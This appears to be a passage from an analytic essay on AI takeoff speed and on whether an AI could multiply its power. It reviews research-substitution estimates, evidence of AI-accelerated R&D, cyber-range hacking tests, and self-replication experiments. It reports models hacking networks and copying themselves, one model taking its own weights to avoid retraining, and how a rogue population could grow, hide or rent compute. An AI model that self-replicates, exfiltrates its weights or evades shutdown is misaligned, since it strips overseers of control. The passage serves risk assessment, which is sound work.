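| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

An explosion also requires that ideas not become harder to find too quickly. When σ is below 1, ideas would have to become easier to find, and so fast that human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, so in their view whether an explosion is possible depends almost entirely on σ.

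Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily computing and research labour can substitute for each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If the companies responded by using much more computing per researcher, the two can probably substitute for each other. This approach gave a σ of 2.58. But the AI models also grew, so an experiment on a nearly full-sized model became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing, σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

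In the second case, the experiments can be smaller than the models they are meant to improve. Suppose the company's research computing is a third of what the largest training run takes. That is enough for a third of one full-sized experiment, or about 330 experiments at a thousandth of the size. If small experiments are a good guide to large models, 330 is enough to be useful, but a million artificial researchers would still have to choose which 330 to run.

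Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. The biggest weakness is that Whitfill and Wu did not observe how much computing went to research. They assumed that every company spent a third as much on research as on training in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, by contrast, estimates that most of OpenAI's computing that year went to experiments and only a minority to the final training of released models. The assumption also means that the number of full-sized experiments a company can run never changes in the data, so the second estimate is based on very little information. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this and say it isn't obvious which version is right.

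Newer models have not settled whether the need for computing power would slow a takeoff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two benefits of better AI: a given chip can do more research work, and fewer tasks are left that only people can do. The second matters because research tasks depend on one another, so the tasks AIs cannot do will hold up the rest. But the model leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments, so it describes only when AI labour can replace human labour.

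Patel thinks that AI research suits automation unusually well because its results are easy to check. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) points out that prediction error on unseen text directly measures progress in pretraining, and that one can also test how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel expects AIs that are good at this work to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the difficulty is in choosing measures that an AI can't satisfy by cheating. Even a perfect measure would not remove the need for computing power, since a model has to be trained before it can be measured.

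### Davidson's compute-centred model

Davidson had already tried to forecast the length of a takeoff in 2023, while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cunningham and colleagues describe his model as an early formal account of takeoff and one of the foundations of the field. It measured hardware and algorithms together as effective compute, so that doubling an algorithm's efficiency counted the same as doubling the number of chips. Davidson considered how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive work, and how much to train one that could do all of it. In the model, AIs sped up investment, chip design and software as they took over more of the work, which brought further automation sooner.

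Davidson's best guess was that the two levels differed by a factor of about 10,000 and that crossing the gap would take about three years. A rough calculation gives a similar time. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 12.5-fold a year, and a 10,000-fold increase takes 3.6 years without any speed-up from AI.

A three-year takeoff is slow by the singularitarians' standards, although it begins well below human level and theirs mostly began at or above it. Davidson's model also included people paying for and building hardware during the takeoff, whereas Yudkowsky had treated hardware as something that an AI either has or can seize.

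### Evidence from inside the companies

By late 2026, AI was doing enough of the research for outsiders to start measuring its effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models have now reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers. The result shows that artificial labour is improving very quickly, but not whether that labour can do without experiments.

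*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents are therefore a major use of computing themselves, and they compete for chips with the experiments they propose. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching over training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Better code of that kind would let a company run more agents on the same chips.

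METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most direct evidence on acceleration, found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast over the past year as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up and saw no bottleneck ahead. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take the explanation largely on trust.

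In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra worked backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI had multiplied researchers' labour. She now works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. Capability comes partly from bigger training runs, whose growth had not sped up, so algorithms must have been improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, speeding up discovery by some factor requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra estimated that AI had multiplied labour by 4 to 9. She then raised this to about 10, because a company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

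The agreement between these numbers is encouraging, but we can infer little about σ from it. In the table, ten times the labour multiplies research effort by 3.2 if σ is 1 and by 2.7 if σ is 0.8, and the evidence from Anthropic is not precise enough to distinguish the two. Yet adding labour can never raise research effort more than sixteenfold if σ is 0.8, whereas it can raise it without limit if σ is 1. The evidence does count against a σ of 0.5, at which no amount of labour could more than double research effort.

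Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, drew much the same conclusion. He thought METR's findings ruled out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, since progress had roughly doubled without any acceleration in computing. They did not rule out a bottleneck that appears somewhat later, which he had always found the most plausible kind. He now expects AI research to be fully automated sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. Even without an explosion, he expects automation to make progress two or three times as fast.

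OpenAI's data on pretraining seemed to show a more dramatic change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plotted how well 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 predicted text from its own code. Their error fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggested a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use chips it had been unable to exploit. In that case the jump came from a small hardware overhang inside one company and won't be repeated once the backlog is gone. This explanation fits the timing well, but it doesn't exclude a contribution from AI.

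Forecasters also disagree about how far AI can progress on fixed hardware. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind said his main difference with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was over the software-only explosion. Erdil described this as a feedback loop on a fixed pool of computing that continues through many factors of ten and produces perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he did not think the evidence justified more. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expected that progress would then probably speed up a lot. He also expected weaknesses such as the models' need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly.

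### How long does one round take?

Even a successful explosion of this kind would be slower than the takeoffs imagined in 2001, because a neural network can't edit itself as a seed AI would. Most of its abilities are in billions of parameters that nobody knows how to rewrite directly, so a fundamentally better network usually requires another training run. According to gw, outside estimates for the length of the largest runs are usually three to four months. If each improvement leads to another 1.1 times as large, the gains per round would double in about two years with rounds of three and a half months, compared to about seven hours with a seed AI's hour-long rounds.

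An AI could shorten each round of training. If it made training ten times as efficient, the same cluster could repeat a four-month run in twelve days. It could also train an existing model further, or improve the programs that use that model, without starting again. But it would have to choose whether to use each efficiency gain to train the next model sooner or to train a more capable one. In Davidson's chart of an intelligence explosion with fixed hardware, progress rises steeply five to eight months after AI takes over the research.

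## Could an AI today multiply its power by taking over computers?

An AI waiting months for its next training run could look for more chips. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to break into the internet's "poorly defended" computers, run on them, and become far more capable. Today's best models can break into computers, at least in tests. But few computers have the hardware to run such a model, and running on more of them would not by itself make the model smarter.

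### Breaking in

The best evidence on break-ins comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated company networks. Until April 2026, no model had completed an AISI test called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

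AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the loss of the twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared to 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

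*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. Its software lacked the latest security updates, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. The test therefore shows that the best models can defeat good defences that nobody is monitoring, but not that they can defeat a company that detects and responds to attacks.

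Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, found that the model could consistently break into a range of targets but not fully hardened ones. It succeeded at 52% of challenges that involved evading detection, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. An AI would need to evade detection to keep the computers it had taken over, and this skill seems to be improving much more slowly than the ability to break in.

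Models have also broken into real systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a several-day intrusion that OpenAI's agents coordinated at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The AISI results suggest that Rogers and Yudkowsky were right to doubt in 2001 that firewalls would stop an AI, and that Bradbury was wrong to rely on them. They also bear on how hard it is to make a worm. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* studied WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive worms of 2017 that used tools leaked from the US National Security Agency. It concluded that the hardest part of making such a worm is developing the break-in tools, and that worst-case versions of the two attacks could have done about $100 billion of damage. The Astra models did original security research during AISI's test, so developing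 these tools is probably getting easier. However, a worm that carries an AI could run on fewer computers than one that destroys data, which can run on almost any.

### Copying itself

AISI lists four things an AI has to do to spread without human help: obtain its own weights (the parameters that training produced), install them on a new computer, get the money or computing power to run more copies, and keep people from regaining control. In AISI's tests of these abilities, called RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of 20 groups of tasks in 2025. But AISI tested each ability separately, so the results didn't show whether a model could do everything in sequence.

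In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested a large part of the sequence at once. Their agents had to break into another computer on their own, copy a complete model onto it, and get the copy to answer questions. In an earlier experiment by another group, the model Qwen2.5-32B had made working copies 70% of the time, but that group had given it access to the target.

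| Model | Released | Runs refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open weights | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
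| Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The samples are small, so 12 successes in 36 runs could reflect a true success rate between about 20% and 50%. But the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is much too large to be due to chance.

The two Qwen models in the table copied themselves. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next target and nobody intervening after the first instruction. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, which are in their companies' data centres, so instead of copying themselves they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

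Each target had one easily exploited flaw, no active defences, and chips good enough to run the model. The agents had the targets' addresses and instructions to copy themselves. An AI on the open internet would have to find its own targets, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle.

There is little evidence that models would try to spread without such instructions. Air and colleagues mention an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition, but only after training on documents about how its developers would retrain it to obey harmful requests. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts to self-replicate, although models' success rate in its tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

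In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. Their review covers only models released by mid-2025, when the best Claude model in the table succeeded 6% of the time. The rating is therefore out of date for the ability to replicate in a laboratory, but still fair for the ability to do so on the open internet, which nobody can responsibly test.

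### Fitting into memory

A model has to be in a computer's memory to run at a useful speed. A model with 10¹² parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Sixty PCs with 16 gigabytes of memory each couldn't hold it, even if their owners' programs took up no space. One server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips has about 1,440 gigabytes of memory on the chips.

Smaller models are much less demanding, and storing each parameter less precisely saves more space at some cost in quality.

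| Model | Memory for parameters | PCs with 16 GB | AI chips that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, half a byte each | 4 GB | 1 | None needed |
| 27 billion, two bytes each | 54 GB | 4 | One A100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | 8 | Two H100s |
| 10¹², half a byte each | 500 GB | 32 | Eight H100s |
| 10¹², one byte each | 1,000 GB | 63 | Eight B200s |

A model that fits in memory can still run slowly, because the computer has to read every parameter the model uses for each token it produces. A PC that reads 50 gigabytes a second could produce about 12 tokens a second with the smallest model in the table. An H100 reads more than 3,000 gigabytes a second. Splitting a larger model among home PCs adds internet delays to every token.

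Size also affects how quickly an AI can spread. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up 119 gigabytes, about 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Sending one copy over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second would take more than four hours. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, which used servers with much better connections, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes.

The seed AI imagined in 2001 was supposed to spread onto ordinary PCs. A small model can do that now, but small models did not defeat Zero Energy. Air and colleagues expect the gap between small models and the most capable ones to narrow, since capable models are getting smaller. In their test, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model matched GPT-5.4's success rate, and a compressed version of it fits on the best graphics card sold for home computers.

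### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Installing chips takes time, so the equivalent of perhaps 12 to 16 million was running. The total sold had tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would put it at around 60 million by now.

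Sixteen million H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold about 1.3 million copies of the one-terabyte model, ignoring the extra memory each task needs. Each copy can work on many tasks at once, so there could be considerably more AI workers than copies.

The chips belong to very few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly everything from such companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each leading laboratory was using in December 2025:

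| Laboratory | Computing power, in H100s |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million chips, or between 38% and 51% of those running. The rest did other work, such as choosing advertisements or running smaller companies' models. These chips have owners who pay for them and want them busy, unlike the home PCs of 2001 that sat idle at night.

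Consumer devices are harder to count. The economist Brad DeLong roughly guesses in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* (2026) that all the world's computers perform about 10²² operations per second, mostly in phones and PCs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts an H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so 16 million of them perform 3 × 10²², three times DeLong's total. By this reckoning, his figure for data centres is about 80 times too low, so his guess deserves little trust. But if it is roughly right for phones and PCs, AI chips now have more computing power than all phones and PCs combined, and they are in far fewer places.

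About ten H100s can perform as many operations per second as the ten million stolen PCs that Bradbury thought an AI would need in 2001. An AI therefore doesn't need to capture a large part of the internet to run well, and one or two servers may be enough. But it does need servers with GPUs like these, and the companies that own most of them can afford good security teams.

### More copies, faster copies and better models

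The simplest way for an AI to use extra hardware is to run more copies of itself, which requires no new training. Copies are most useful when they can work separately and the AI can recognise a good answer. They don't help with a problem that a single copy has no chance of solving. If one copy has a 5% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten independent copies and 99.4% with a hundred.

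An AI could also use more hardware to run each copy faster, again without training, by splitting the model's work among more chips or giving each chip fewer tasks. This becomes inefficient fairly soon. Running copies four times as fast might mean running only an eighth as many. The chips also need very fast links between them, which captured servers in different places may lack.

An AI can get better answers from the same model by running it for longer or comparing several attempts, though how much this helps depends on the task. Making a model smarter in general usually takes more training. Grok 4's training took about 350 million H100-hours, so an AI with 10,000 captured H100s would need about four years to repeat it, even if slow connections caused no delay. It could train a small model much sooner, or adapt an existing one, but neither would let it overtake the leading laboratories.

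The Zero Energy test illustrates the difference between running more copies of a model and using a better one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The older model might eventually have succeeded with more attempts, but its results don't indicate how many it would have needed.

A neural network that took over a thousand servers would run as a thousand copies of the same mind, rather than merging them into one greater mind as Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to do. The copies could do AI research together and might discover a better training method, but they would occupy the chips they needed for their experiments.

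A frontier model might be unable to copy itself onto the computers it captured, because it would first have to obtain its own weights. Without them, it could only install a weaker model, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. It might direct the copies of that weaker model from its own data centre, but its developers could then stop the frontier model by switching off one system.

### Would a rogue population grow?

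As with the reactor in Yudkowsky's comparison, the population of a self-copying AI grows when k is above 1. Here k is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. If a copy makes n attempts and each succeeds with probability p, then

k = n × p

In experiments by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target and 6% against the last. At those rates it would need between 6 and 17 attempts per copy, which would take less than a day. Companies typically took ten days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite. With a steady supply of similar targets, the number of copies would therefore grow. But few servers on the internet have suitable chips, and most of those are probably harder to enter than the test machines. If the copies run out of targets, n is small and k falls below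 1 however well the AI hides.

Palisade Research, where Air and colleagues work, has also published a simulator of the worst case. According to Live in the Future, the simulator shows Claude Opus 4.6 producing 13,000 copies in twelve hours under ideal conditions, which Palisade calls an upper bound, not a forecast. Compounding gives the same number. With an 81% success rate and 45 minutes per attempt, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 sixteen times in twelve hours, to about 13,000. If each copy took up two H100s, the population would at this rate fill every running AI chip in the world after about twenty hours.

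But Opus 4.6 was installing copies of Qwen, which is much worse at installing further copies. With a 19% success rate, one AI becomes about 16 in twelve hours (1.19¹⁶ ≈ 16). With a 6% rate, it becomes two or three. The simulator's figure would apply only if the copies were as capable as Opus 4.6, which would require someone to steal its weights or release an equally good model.

A large population would also be easier to notice. A copy on two H100s draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads. That is about as much as an electric kettle and would not stand out in a data centre. A million such copies would draw more than 2 gigawatts, which is more than all of OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. They would also produce unusual network traffic and keep chips busy when the owners expected them to be free. Air and colleagues point out that AI companies routinely move large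 models around, so a single copy might go unnoticed there. Hiding becomes harder with every added copy, because people who find one will start looking for the others.

#### Renting instead of stealing

An AI could avoid some of these problems by renting computers. Air and colleagues put the rent at $5–8 an hour for the two H100s that run Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and $1–2 for the single A100 that runs the smaller model. If a copy earns more than its rent, it can spend the surplus on another copy. With a 10% surplus every week, the population doubles in a little over seven weeks.

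| Copies on two H100s each | Yearly rent |
|---|---|
| 1 | $44,000–70,000 |
| 1,000 | $44–70 million |
| 1 million | $44–70 billion |

A thousand copies would cost about as much to run as a medium-sized company, and an AI might earn that through honest work or fraud. A million would cost roughly the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. They would also need two million H100s at a time when demand had already pushed rental prices up by about 30% in a year. Each additional copy would probably earn less than the last, because the AI would take the best-paid work first and compete with legitimate AIs for it. Cloud companies can also close a suspicious customer's account faster than millions of PC owners can clean up an infection.

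#### Who expects a large population?

METR described this threat in 2024 and saw no decisive barrier to rogue AIs multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or millions of people. A small share of the world's chips would be enough. Even 1% of the chips running at the end of 2025 would amount to at least 120,000 H100s, enough to run 60,000 copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, each of which could handle several tasks at once.

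Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks people may soon be unable to shut such an AI down. Landymore, in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, quotes him as predicting that it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. The Decoder also reports Palisade's point that the copies could cross borders more easily than the police could. This is a good reason to expect some copies to survive a clean-up, but survival doesn't guarantee growth. Old computer worms circulated for years after most owners had fixed the flaws they used, without taking over the internet.

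Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate attacks than about an AI spreading on its own. The AI companies also seem less concerned about replication than they were. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped it from the capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it. Both decisions came before AISI's December results. The distinction between criminals and rogue AIs may also not matter much in practice, because a criminal who releases a self-copying AI may be no more able to stop it than anyone else.

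Present evidence suggests that a capable open-weight model could run thousands of copies of itself, especially if it can pay to rent computers. Millions seem unlikely while the necessary chips are expensive, busy and mostly controlled by a few companies. That estimate would rise quickly if models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could run on a home PC, because an AI could then use the badly protected machines that the singularitarians had in mind.
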